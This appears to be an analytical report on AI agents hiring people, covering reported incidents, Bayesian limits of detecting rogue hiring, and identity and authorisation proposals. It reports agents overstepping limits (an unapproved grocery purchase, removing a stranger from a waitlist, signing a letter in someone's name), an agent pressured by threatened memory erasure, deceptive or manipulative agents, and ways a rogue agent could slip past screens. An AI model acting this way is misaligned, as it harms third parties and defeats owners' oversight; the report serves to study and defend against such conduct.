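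Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* uses "rogue" in the everyday sense of disobedient. The agents were overstepping, because they had a principal and AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert. The maintainer couldn't have known this, because the government institute's agents looked like a few strangers with no connection to it.

AISI's account doesn't mention the agent hiring or paying anyone. But its approach to the maintainer fits the warning sign that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed, recruiting human assistance through manipulation. The agent needed a person to do something for it and tried to get this without paying, so anyone watching only for job postings and payments would have missed it.

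### A gym class and a mug shop

OpenAI responded that the tests took place in "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). A few days later, Australian media reported a case from ordinary use.

A man named Andrew asked his personal agent, which ran on Claude through the open-source framework OpenClaw, to book him into a popular morning gym class. According to The Indian Express, the agent reported that it had found a way to book classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him to the top of the waiting list for another class. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third, and told him afterwards. It couldn't undo the removal when he asked, so he had it draft an email warning the software provider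 about the flaw.

ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, pointed out that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal. The agent therefore overstepped, but by less than the headlines suggested. People often make a request by asking whether something is possible, and the only way to move up a waiting list is to pass the people ahead. The agent presented the removal as a test of whether the booking system checked for permission. Andrew's approval wouldn't have made the removal acceptable, because he had no right to give away another customer's place.

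The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis used OpenClaw to build an agent called Cass and deliberately gave it more freedom. It had email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. Fry released a video about it in May, according to Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026). Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes what Cass did.

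Fry's team asked Cass to report a pothole. It filed a complaint with the right address, but overstepped by also writing to Fry's member of Parliament and signing the letter with Fry's name. Later the team told Cass to sell a novelty mug by 9 a.m. or have its memory erased. It emailed a newspaper's technology editor and pitched the mug to the Science Museum, but sold nothing. Those messages were probably within its authority, since anyone who tells an agent to sell something can expect it to contact buyers and journalists.

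There is no record of Cass hiring anyone, although it had a payment card and hiring would have helped at least once. It tried to buy 50 paperclips but failed to get past checks designed to stop software, and the attempt cost more than $100 in AI usage. A person could have bought the paperclips in minutes. This is slight evidence that agents don't naturally turn to hiring when they get stuck, but it comes from one agent over two weeks.

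Fry also used a second phone to pose as an engineer called George and talked Cass into revealing its passwords and API keys. Cass then posted them on a public website. If a stranger had used them to hire someone, the hire wouldn't have fitted any of the four kinds well, because someone other than the principal would have been in control.

### The closest cases to an unauthorised hire

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes the egg order. Its author, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler, was trying out Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen there for $13.19.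 Delivery, other fees and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43.

Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had failed to do so. Fowler found out about the purchase when his credit card app sent an alert to his phone.

This is almost the same as the invented case of the woman who asks what a courier would cost and finds that her agent has hired one. But Operator bought groceries from a company, which then sent somebody to deliver them. Operator didn't choose the worker or write the instructions. It still paid for a person to make a trip that nobody had asked for, so this counts as an overstepping hire if the term includes ordering a delivery.

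In one experiment, an agent came closer to employing someone directly, but it didn't succeed. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop for staff at the company's offices. When an employee reported that people were taking things without paying, Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

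Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ people. Claudius backed down, saying that the job would need the CEO's approval anyway. But the CEO was also an AI agent, and it granted Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The more reliable safeguard was that Claudius could not buy anything without going through a human.

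In a third case, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid a real person to deliver beer, according to Semafor. Semafor did not report whether the organisers had approved this or whether they minded.

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of an agent with no principal hiring a person. The "Cursor Agent" listings on RentAHuman may have been attempts to hire people without a developer's knowledge, but nobody has established that.

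### Where overstepping begins

The beer delivery could have been an approved, standing-authority or overstepping hire, depending on what the organisers had agreed to. Suppose the agent overstepped, because its job was only to answer questions about the timetable, and the organisers were delighted when the beer arrived. Their thanks would come too late to make this an approved hire, but the agent could reasonably take them as permission to do the same next time. A second, identical order could then be a standing-authority hire. Because nobody had written down a new rule, someone checking the records a month later would have trouble working out when the permission began.

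A very broad instruction is hard for an agent to overstep. Andon Labs told Luna to "do whatever it wanted" with the shop, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. The attempt was useless to the shop, but hiring was part of Luna's job, so the mistake was within its authority. An outsider might find an unexplained job offer from an AI on another continent more alarming than a rogue agent's request to move a parcel.

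Luna also had less freedom than the slogan implied. Moneywise reports that people at Andon Labs still approved significant purchases. Whether a hire needed approval would depend on what the company counted as significant.

A vague suggestion can lead an agent to deal with far more people than its owner intended. Dan Botero, an engineer, suggested that his agent try to get a government job. He lent it a virtual card with a limited budget to buy a web domain, and asked it to pay him back. Axios' *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs* (2026) reports that the agent applied for 278 jobs and ended up doing a trial copywriting assignment for a company that sold menopause supplements.

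This agent was looking for work rather than hiring people, but it shows a weakness in using a card limit to control an agent. The limit capped how much of Botero's money the agent could spend, but didn't restrict how many employers it contacted. If an agent like this earned its own money and paid a worker with it, the card limit wouldn't apply and its owner might never get an alert.

Other owners don't check what their agents are doing. In September 2026, Meta's AI arranged a sale on Facebook Marketplace and gave the buyer the seller's pickup address. The seller found out when the buyer turned up at his home (Kinchlow, 2026, *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*). The buyer wasn't working for the AI, but a worker hired by an agent could arrive just as unexpectedly. Whether the AI overstepped depends on what the seller had allowed it to do, and people often agree to a setting and then forget about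 it.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

A proven case of an ownerless AI hiring a person would be major news, so probably nobody has found one and kept it quiet. It is much more likely that such hires could happen without anyone being able to prove it.

Hiring records usually identify an account. In a test transcript published by ARC Evals, the team that ran the early TaskRabbit experiments, the site's notice identifies the hirer as "Mary", although an AI model was handling the conversation. Payment records are improving, and Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google system that can show what information each party to a disputed purchase received. But people check these records only after someone disputes a purchase, and a worker who was paid has no reason to do that.

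Unauthorised hires may also be recorded as something else. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* accurately describes the egg order as an unauthorised transaction, but someone searching the database for cases of AI hiring people could easily miss it.

News reports can also overstate what an AI did. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, attributes the dismissal at Andon Market to the AI, but people at the company carried it out. A headline saying that a rogue agent had hired someone would also need careful checking.

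When an agent oversteps its instructions by hiring someone, its owner might notice. Fowler noticed his agent's overstep within minutes, and as a journalist he had a column in which to report it. Most people who lost $31 would complain to the company or let it go. A rogue agent has no owner to see the charge, and the worker it hires may think the job was an ordinary one. Even AISI, which has its own security team, did not detect misbehaviour that began on 25 July until 28 July.

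Some invented numbers show how much the reporting rate matters. Suppose that one in 50 overstepping hires gets reported publicly. If there were ten such hires, the chance that none would be reported is about 82%, but if there were 200, it is less than 2%. An absence of reports would therefore be good evidence that there weren't hundreds of such hires, but almost no evidence that there weren't ten. Now suppose that only one in 1,000 rogue hires gets reported, because rogue agents have no owner to complain. Even with 200 rogue hires, the chance of no reports would be about 82%. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but the rate for rogue hires is almost certainly lower.

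## How authorised hiring hides rogue hiring

No rogue hire has been confirmed, so anyone looking for one has to start from events that also happen innocently, such as an AI paying somebody to move a parcel. They can use probability theory to work out fairly exactly how much suspicion such an event deserves. It usually deserves little, and it deserves less as authorised hiring grows.

### Evidence that fits every explanation

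Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) is a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares some evidence to a fever. A high temperature is a good sign that a patient is ill but doesn't help much to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause it. Heuer thought analysts often went wrong by picking a favourite explanation and gathering facts that fitted it, without noticing that the same facts fitted other explanations just as well.

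When an AI agent hires a person, the hiring alone doesn't show whether the agent is authorised or rogue. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed investigators who pointed to an agent that worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no human could do. This is excellent evidence that software was at work, but authorised agents can also work without sleep, so it is almost no help in telling whether anyone was in control.

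The GPT-4 test shows how easily people can mistake authorised hiring for rogue hiring. According to *AI Finds A Way*, media reports initially presented the TaskRabbit hire as a chilling sign of an AI acting on its own, although researchers had suggested it.

Heuer's remedy was a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. For each cell, the analyst can ask how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. If 90% of rogue posts have some feature and only 1% of authorised posts do, the ratio is 90. If half of each have it, the ratio is 1, and the feature doesn't help tell them apart even if it looks sinister.

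According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A $30 parcel job doesn't undermine the hypothesis that a traveller's agent posted it, so it is at most weak evidence that a rogue agent did.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood ratio shows how far an observation should move someone's opinion. To know where they should end up, they also need to know where they started. Bayes' rule combines the two:

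> odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with R for rogue, A for authorised and E for the evidence:

> P(R | E) / P(A | E) = [P(R) / P(A)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | A)]

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a disease that one person has for every four who don't. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%, so someone who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

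When a screen flags 90% of rogue posts, people often wrongly assume that 90% of the posts it flags are rogue. The mistake is easier to see in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, in which 57% of the people who died in 2000 were senior citizens. That doesn't mean 57% of senior citizens died that year.

### Ten rogue posts in two markets

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that rogue agents post ten jobs in a month, and that a very good screen flags 90% of rogue posts and wrongly flags 1% of authorised ones. The table shows the results in a small market and in one a hundred times larger.

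| | Small market | Large market |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by agents | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Rogue posts | 10 | 10 |
| Rogue posts flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Authorised posts flagged | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 48% | about 0.9% |

The screen works equally well in both markets, with a likelihood ratio of 90. But the odds that a post is rogue start at 1 to 99 in the small market and 1 to 9,999 in the large one. Multiplying by 90 gives nearly even odds in the first case and about 1 to 111 in the second.

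Even if the screen caught all ten rogue posts in the large market, only about 1% of its flags would be right. To bring that share back to 48%, it would have to wrongly flag only about one authorised post in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

Computer security has faced this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs about 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be right, a system that caught every break-in could wrongly flag only one in 100,000 harmless events. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right. Several of the systems whose test results he reviewed gave false alarms ten to a thousand times too often. Those systems are obsolete, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

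Axelsson also worried about the person answering the alarms. Studies of people running power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. He repeated old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. An agent could similarly post its jobs at the busiest time of the month.

Still, a screen whose flags are right 0.9% of the time could be worth having. If each of the 1,009 flags in the large market took half an hour to check, one person could get through them in about three months and find nine rogue agents. But this works only if a check can show whether the agent is rogue. A platform's staff might manage that by looking at payment records and contacting the account holder, but an outsider with only the listing could check for half an hour and learn nothing.

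*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma in which acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting. A hiring platform might, for instance, wait for a second flag on the same account before investigating. This would work well only if the screen's mistakes were random, because a harmless client who always makes unusual requests would set off the screen every time.

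### Why a count of hires fails as a signpost

Someone who can't judge individual posts might instead watch the total number of people agents hire each month. Heuer recommended deciding in advance which future observations would change an analyst's mind, partly because this makes them harder to explain away later. The monthly total looks like a natural choice because it is fairly easy to understand and a platform could measure it.

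But in the large market, which has 100,000 posts a month, ten rogue posts are 0.01% of the total. Even if demand never changed and posts were independent of each other, chance would typically move that total up or down by about 316, its square root. Rogue agents would have to post several hundred jobs in a month to stand out.

Real markets vary much more than this. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* covers just over two weeks of listings, during which the daily number fell from about 35 in launch week to between 10 and 15. A new connector or a burst of publicity could easily add thousands of posts to a large market. A 5% rise in authorised hiring in one month would add 5,000 posts, 500 times as many as the rogue agents made.

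Counting flags works better than counting posts, but only in the small market. With no rogue posts, the screen should raise about ten flags there. With ten rogue posts, it should raise about 19. There is less than a 1% chance of seeing that many flags without any rogue posts, so a manager who saw 19 would have good reason to investigate. In the large market, ten rogue posts raise the expected number of flags from 1,000 to 1,009, but the actual number typically varies by about 32 through chance alone.

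Bollinger and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with internet traffic to the companies that run advanced AI models. They consider this traffic one of the best places to look for an uncontrolled agent, because most agents need to query such a model. But they don't think its volume alone is a reliable signal, because so many legitimate developers also generate it.

### Dilution

Authorised hiring weakens the evidence in more than one way. The example so far shows only dilution, in which added innocent posts lower the odds that any particular post is rogue without changing the likelihood ratio. Axelsson expected the same in computer security, because faster computers would produce more records and break-ins probably wouldn't increase as quickly.

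Dilution happens only if authorised hiring grows faster than rogue hiring. If the large market had 1,000 rogue posts instead of ten, the share of flags that are right would return to about 48%. Authorised hiring will probably grow faster, at least for now, because companies are spending money to promote it and customers want errands done.

A platform can partly undo dilution by screening a smaller group of posts. If accounts less than a month old made 1,000 of the 100,000 posts, including all ten rogue ones, the screen would work as well on those 1,000 posts as it does in the small market. This stops working if rogue agents buy or steal older accounts.

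### Resemblance

The more rogue and authorised hiring look alike, the lower the likelihood ratio. If rogue agents learn to write more ordinary posts, the screen might catch only 9% of them instead of 90%. If authorised agents start doing things that used to look suspicious, the screen might wrongly flag 10% of their posts instead of 1%. Either change lowers the ratio from 90 to 9, and then only about 8% of flags are right, even in the small market.

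Authorised hiring has already made several clues to rogue hiring less useful. Paying a worker in cryptocurrency might once have seemed odd, but marketplaces now offer it as a standard option. Andon Labs' shop manager kept its camera off and didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. RentAHuman's homepage suggests hiring someone to "collect a package", which is what the rogue agent in the locker example wanted.

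Rogue agents may not need to imitate authorised ones for their job posts to look normal. An agent that has lost its owner would probably run on the same kind of model as other agents and follow the same instructions for posting a job. Telling agents apart seems even harder than telling them from humans. One software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that looking for technical differences between agents and humans would be "futile", since both increasingly use the same devices and websites.

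An AI safety researcher suspected, in an interview, that the first rogue AIs might behave strangely or irrationally, for example by replaying patterns from their training data. A screen might catch such agents quite easily, but that wouldn't mean it would also catch careful ones.

### A common cause

A strong correlation between authorised and rogue hiring wouldn't make one a good measure of the other. The availability of cheaper and more capable agents could be a confounder, increasing both without either causing the other.

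In that case, the count of authorised hires would give some information about the danger, but mostly by reflecting how capable agents were and how many people used them. Someone who already knew those things would learn little more from the count. It could also fall without the danger falling. If governments closed every marketplace for agents, the count would collapse, but a rogue agent on a rented server would keep running. If agents learned to do more of their work without human help, authorised hiring might fall just as they became better at surviving alone.

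Counts of misbehaviour have a similar problem. Bollinger and colleagues cite a project that searched more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. Each agent may have become more likely to misbehave, more people may have been using agents, or more of them may have been posting what they saw. Probably all three contributed, but the total alone can't show how much each did.

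Human habits may also contribute to both authorised and rogue hiring. Several of the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expected oversight to weaken as agents prove useful. Owners who trust their agents check on them less, so they are more willing to let them hire without asking and more likely to forget that an agent is still running.

Authorised hiring might lead directly to rogue hiring. In the locker example, the company could have given its agent a wallet and permission to hire couriers before it closed. The next courier hired after the closure would then be a rogue hire, even though the agent had not changed. If many rogue hires start this way, a platform could learn more about rogue hiring by counting the agents that still spend money after their owners stop logging in than by counting all hires.

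### Small marketplaces

The objection that dedicated marketplaces are too small to hide much is right about dilution. At 10 to 15 listings a day, RentAHuman would have had a few hundred a month after its launch. In a market with 400 posts a month, the hypothetical screen would wrongly flag about four authorised posts. If one post were rogue, nearly one flag in five would be correct on average.

So a marketplace's own staff can monitor it closely while it is small. Small size helps outsiders much less, because the posts look ordinary even when there are few of them. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the site is still small. On 3 December, RentAHuman's homepage showed the number of worker profiles but not the number of jobs that agents had posted. A rogue agent could also use a larger platform, where the small marketplace's staff wouldn't see it.

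### Agents that avoid conspicuous sites

A rogue agent might well avoid RentAHuman because the site is famous for letting AIs hire people. Authorised hiring there then wouldn't be hiding any rogue hiring, and closing the site would do very little to stop rogue agents from hiring people.

But the agent would then be among the hundreds of thousands of human clients on a platform like Upwork. Dilution there is far worse, and it was already bad before agents started hiring. The agent would also face identity checks and have to pass for a human, so it might not prefer Upwork.

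A rogue agent might also hire hardly anyone. A cybersecurity researcher interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues pointed out that human attackers usually depend on other people, for example to buy stolen passwords, whereas a rogue AI could carry out a whole attack alone. Finding little sign of rogue hiring on a marketplace would then be poor evidence that no rogue agent existed.

Heuer illustrates this point with India's 1998 nuclear tests. American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. He thought they should have asked whether they could expect to see any sign if India were hiding its preparations. The same question applies to a watcher who finds no rogue agents on RentAHuman.

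The conspicuous sites might still catch rogue agents that are careless, confused or following the instructions that came with their software. Those would probably be the easiest to shut down, and finding one early would be valuable even if cleverer ones stayed hidden.

### Jobs that keep an agent running

The case for treating hiring as a sign of a rogue agent is strongest when the job is to provide somewhere for the agent to run or accounts for it to work through. An agent with no owner needs these, but an authorised agent normally gets them from its principal and has little reason to ask a stranger for them.

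Suppose that two of the ten rogue posts in the large market ask a worker to rent a server in their own name and hand over the login, while only one in 10,000 authorised posts asks for this. The likelihood ratio is 2,000. A search for such requests would find about twelve posts, two of them rogue, and an investigator could look closely at all of them. The search would miss the other eight rogue posts.

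Requests for accounts are weaker evidence of a rogue agent, because criminals want accounts too. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found that eight of 303 listings asked workers to open accounts in bulk, and considered malicious humans the likely explanation. If 2.6% of ordinary listings ask for accounts, the likelihood ratio is at most about 38, even if every rogue agent asks for them. One requester offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform. The paper interpreted this as recruitment of money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. That is probably right, since criminals have recruited money mules for years and there is no confirmed case of a rogue agent doing so, although an AI that couldn't open a bank account might also want such accounts.

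Even requests for servers may become more ordinary. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that would earn money online, pay for their own computing and copy themselves across cloud platforms to keep running. People may launch such agents as experiments or businesses, and could be happy for them to rent servers, so the job alone wouldn't show that an agent was rogue.

Air and colleagues distinguish agents that people deliberately release to spread from agents that start copying themselves unprompted, and say the second case faces additional barriers. If so, criminals may release self-copying agents before any agent escapes by itself. An agent controlled by a criminal would also need servers and accounts.

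Upkeep jobs still have the highest likelihood ratio of anything visible in a listing, but this depends on the agent stating what it wants. An agent that had a phone delivered to an office, as in the locker example, would list the job as a parcel delivery. It could also rent a server directly from a company that accepts cryptocurrency, without mentioning servers to a worker.

### Learning what normal looks like

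A large authorised market also gives platforms many examples of normal behaviour, which they could use to make their screens more accurate. If a platform cut the share of authorised posts it wrongly flags from 1% to 0.01% without catching fewer rogue posts, about 47% of the flags in the large market would be right, which would offset nearly all the dilution.

A bigger sample at least lets the platform measure its mistakes. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a test of seven rules produced one false alarm among 252 listings that the researchers considered harmless. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 2.2%. In a market of 100,000 posts, that would mean between about ten and 2,200 false alarms. The rules are meant to catch abuse rather than rogue agents, but a screen for rogue agents would need the same kind of testing.

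More authorised posts don't help measure the share of rogue posts that the screen catches, which is the other half of the likelihood ratio. Measuring that would require confirmed rogue posts, and there aren't any. Researchers could make test cases by telling agents to behave as if they had no owner, but real rogue agents might act differently. Axelsson noted that, in tests, detection systems caught a much smaller share of attacks they hadn't seen before.

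The alternative is to flag unusual activity, which catches rogue agents only if they behave unusually. An AI security engineer who had worked on this for years told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that", and that descriptions of known threats written by people had worked better. Axelsson also warned that an intruder can gradually train such a system to accept his behaviour. If a rogue agent posted harmless errands for three months, the system would come to treat its activity as normal.

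Data on normal behaviour seem most useful for comparing an account with its own past. If a bakery's agent has hired two delivery drivers a week for a year and suddenly asks strangers to open bank accounts, something has probably gone wrong. The agent may have overstepped its authority, or someone may have stolen the account. This comparison is a good way to detect trouble on established accounts, but it doesn't help with a rogue agent that opens a new account.

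### Which observations still separate the explanations

The table below applies Heuer's method to several possible observations. The entries are rough judgements of how often each observation would occur, because nobody has the data to measure this. The last column covers people who use the platform for crime, with or without an agent.

| Observation | Authorised agent | Overstepping agent | Rogue agent | Human criminal |
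|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job posted through an API key or MCP | common | common | common | fairly common |
| Small errand with no stated purpose | common | common | common | common |
| Posts in bursts or at all hours | common | common | common | fairly common |
| Worker must open accounts for someone else | rare | rare | fairly common | common |
| Worker must rent a server and hand over the login | rare | rare | fairly common | occasional |
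| Named principal denies the hire | rare | common | common, if it names one | common |
| Hiring continues after the owner has closed down | very rare | very rare | common | occasional |

A worker or a journalist is most likely to see the observations in the first three rows, which have likelihood ratios close to 1. A strange errand from an AI at 4 a.m. is about equally likely in every column, so it should leave people about as suspicious as they were before.

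Requests for accounts separate rogue agents from authorised ones fairly well, but they are an even stronger sign of criminals. A denial from the named principal is good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. It could also mean that an attacker has taken over the agent with instructions hidden in a web page or message, a technique called prompt injection. The principal would then be telling the truth, because the agent would be working for the attacker. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* lists prompt injection as a possible way that agents come to hire people, although it found no examples.

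The strongest evidence of a rogue agent in the table is that it keeps hiring after its owner has closed down, because an agent working for someone would almost never do this. The likelihood ratio would be higher still if investigators could rule out a former employee or thief using the owner's passwords. But someone has to know who the owner was to notice this, which requires records that link the agent to a person or company.

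Several clues together can be much stronger evidence than one. If two clues are independent under each explanation, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two clues with ratios of 20 have a combined ratio of 400. But clues from a single listing often aren't independent. Someone buying accounts for fraud is also likely to pay in cryptocurrency and ask for secrecy, so multiplying the ratios for all three clues would overstate the evidence.

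Evidence from outside the listing is more likely to be independent. Bollinger and colleagues think signs of an AI copying itself across servers would be highly valuable, though hard for outsiders to see without help from regulators. Suppose investigators found such an agent, and the wallet that paid for its servers had also paid a courier $30 to move a parcel. The courier's job would then be important evidence, because it could lead them to an address, a phone and a witness. If they had seen the job first, they would have learned almost nothing from it.

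## Tracing a hire to someone who answers for it

A job listing reveals little about whether anyone is in charge of the agent that posted it. Platforms could get better evidence by asking authorised agents to prove that someone answers for them. Rogue agents couldn't honestly do this, so as more authorised agents had such proof, lacking it would become more suspicious. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have proposed several kinds of proof. Many of these could identify an agent's principal, but it is harder to show that the principal wanted a particular hire.

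### Labels and duties to disclose

The simplest measure would be to label each listing with how it reached the site. RentAHuman already recorded this in its account IDs in February 2026, so it could have shown "posted through an API key" where that was true. Instead, it labelled nearly every requester human.

Such a label would mainly help with counting. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on identifying agents, suggests that governments and the public could use statistics based on agent identifiers to see how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

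The value of a stronger badge, such as "verified agent", would depend on who did the verifying. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Dubious sites probably had the most to gain from looking respectable, and an easily obtained badge for agents could attract dubious requesters for the same reason.

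Governments can also require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act as an example, but points out that someone who knows they are talking to an AI may still not know which one. A worker also wouldn't know whose AI it was.

Disclosure would have helped the people who applied to Andon Labs' shop without realising that an AI was interviewing them. It would do much less to expose a rogue agent, because a regulator needs a person or company to enforce a duty to disclose against, and a rogue agent has no person or company behind it.

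### Checking who pays

A platform could instead check the identity of whoever funds the account. This would be a form of what Chan, Wei and colleagues call "identity binding", which means confirming someone's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to car registration. A passer-by can't tell the owner's name from a number plate, but the police can look it up. Similarly, a platform could keep the requester's name on file without showing it to the worker.

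Banks already have to identify their customers, so a payment from an ordinary bank account can usually lead investigators to a person or company. An email address often leads only to a pseudonym, and a cryptocurrency wallet may not lead to anyone. A hiring site could accept bank payments with little further checking and ask for identity documents from people who pay in cryptocurrency.

Gig platforms have had commercial reasons to verify workers, since passengers want to know that someone has checked their driver. When an agent does the hiring, the worker needs similar reassurance about the customer. Chan, Wei and colleagues expect platforms to play a large part in spreading identity binding, partly because people may be more willing to deal with an agent if a real person is responsible for it.

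In the locker example, a company had closed but its agent was still hiring couriers. An identity check when the account opened would have given the platform the name of a founder to call. If she said she thought the agent had been shut down along with the company, the platform would have strong evidence of a rogue hire. But someone would still have to call her, and the check wouldn't show whether she had known about hires made before the company closed.

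### Identifiers for agents

An identity check on an account doesn't distinguish between the agents that use it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier. An instance is roughly one chat session, so two customers' agents would have different IDs even if they used the same model. Each ID could come with information such as the company running the agent, past incidents and links to any agents that created it.

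Those links could help when an agent divides up its work. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates several others to make scam phone calls, using different AI companies' services. Police start with the record of a call and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. A hiring platform could use the same method to discover that one agent had ordered several errands that seemed unrelated but together tracked someone's movements.

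An ID is only useful if a platform can confirm that the named issuer issued it, that nobody has altered it and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Otherwise a rogue agent could copy the ID of a respectable one. The platform also has to trust the issuer, and digital signatures can't guarantee that the issuer is trustworthy.

The paper lists crowdwork platforms among the places where it might be worth requiring IDs, because an AI that can contact people and persuade them to act could have a much larger effect on the world. But it recommends only limited experiments, and says that services should still admit agents without IDs but could restrict how much those agents do.

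### Signed permission to hire

Even a genuine ID doesn't prove that the agent has permission to hire anyone. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for the user to sign that permission. It extends OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another, or give a calendar app access to their flight bookings. For the woman with the parcel, it could work like this:

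1. She logs in to an identity provider, such as Google.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The company that supplies the agent could do this for her in the background.
3. She signs a delegation token, a digital permission that refers to both her identity record and the agent's. It might allow the agent to spend up to $40 on a courier before Friday.
4. The agent presents the token to the marketplace.
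5. The marketplace checks the two records with the provider, makes sure that the token is still valid and compares the job with what the token allows.

The marketplace would then know that it was dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represented and what that person had allowed. This could prevent some hires that the person hadn't authorised. If the woman had asked only for a price, her token would cover searching for couriers but not paying one, so the marketplace could refuse the job. An expiry date would also help stop abandoned agents from hiring, as long as owners didn't sign permissions that lasted for years.

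Most people wouldn't want to write precise permissions for every errand. South and colleagues suggest that an AI could translate ordinary instructions into strict rules for the user to review, but they acknowledge that the user might miss a mistake in the translation. For example, "Sort out my parcel" could become permission to hire anybody for anything to do with parcels, and a hire the user never intended would then have a valid signature.

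The strength of the proof also depends on the identity behind it. The proposal allows that identity to be as simple as an email account, as many apps do now. A rogue agent that could open an email account might be able to register as both the user and the agent, and sign its own permission. A marketplace would need to know how carefully the provider had checked that the user was a real person.

Researchers have since worked on keeping permissions within bounds as agents pass work to one another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, describes cryptographic methods that stop an agent from giving another agent more authority than it has itself. A system called Bounded Agents tracks past actions and budgets so it can reject forbidden combinations. Another, VERA, lets someone withdraw one link in a chain of authority without cutting off a shared agent that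 has another valid, independent link. For example, if two firms shared an agent and one of them closed, the agent could keep working for the other.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It invited comments until 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on how to stop people from later denying what they had authorised. According to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses, and a project to demonstrate the technology is still planned. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, reports that NIST has released a summary of the comments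 and will review further feedback on a rolling basis.

NIST's paper covers agents that can access companies' own systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A company usually knows its employees and can decide which of their agents to trust. A hiring marketplace deals with strangers' agents, so it would also need a way to judge identity records issued elsewhere. NIST's work could still help marketplaces indirectly if companies' agents started carrying standard credentials.

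### Payment mandates

Payment systems could provide similar proof. AP2, a Google protocol for payments by agents, uses signed statements, called mandates, that authorise an agent to spend money on someone's behalf. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a mandate limits how much the principal can lose and leaves a record that is hard to deny. If a small business signed a mandate for $500 of deliveries a month, the mandate could link a payment to a courier back to the business.

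Mandates weren't designed for hiring, though. Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 doesn't check the quality of the work, hold money in escrow until the work is done or provide a way to get money back. A marketplace would have to add these features. A mandate could also remain valid after the principal stops monitoring the agent, so a closed business's agent might keep hiring until the mandate expired or the money ran out.

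An agent that holds the signing key can approve its own spending. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps the key in a separate program, to which the agent can only send requests. The program checks each payment against the owner's rules, such as a spending limit, a list of approved recipients and a review of the first payment to anyone new. Payments that pass go through automatically, and the rest go to the owner's phone for review. Major changes to the rules require a biometric check.

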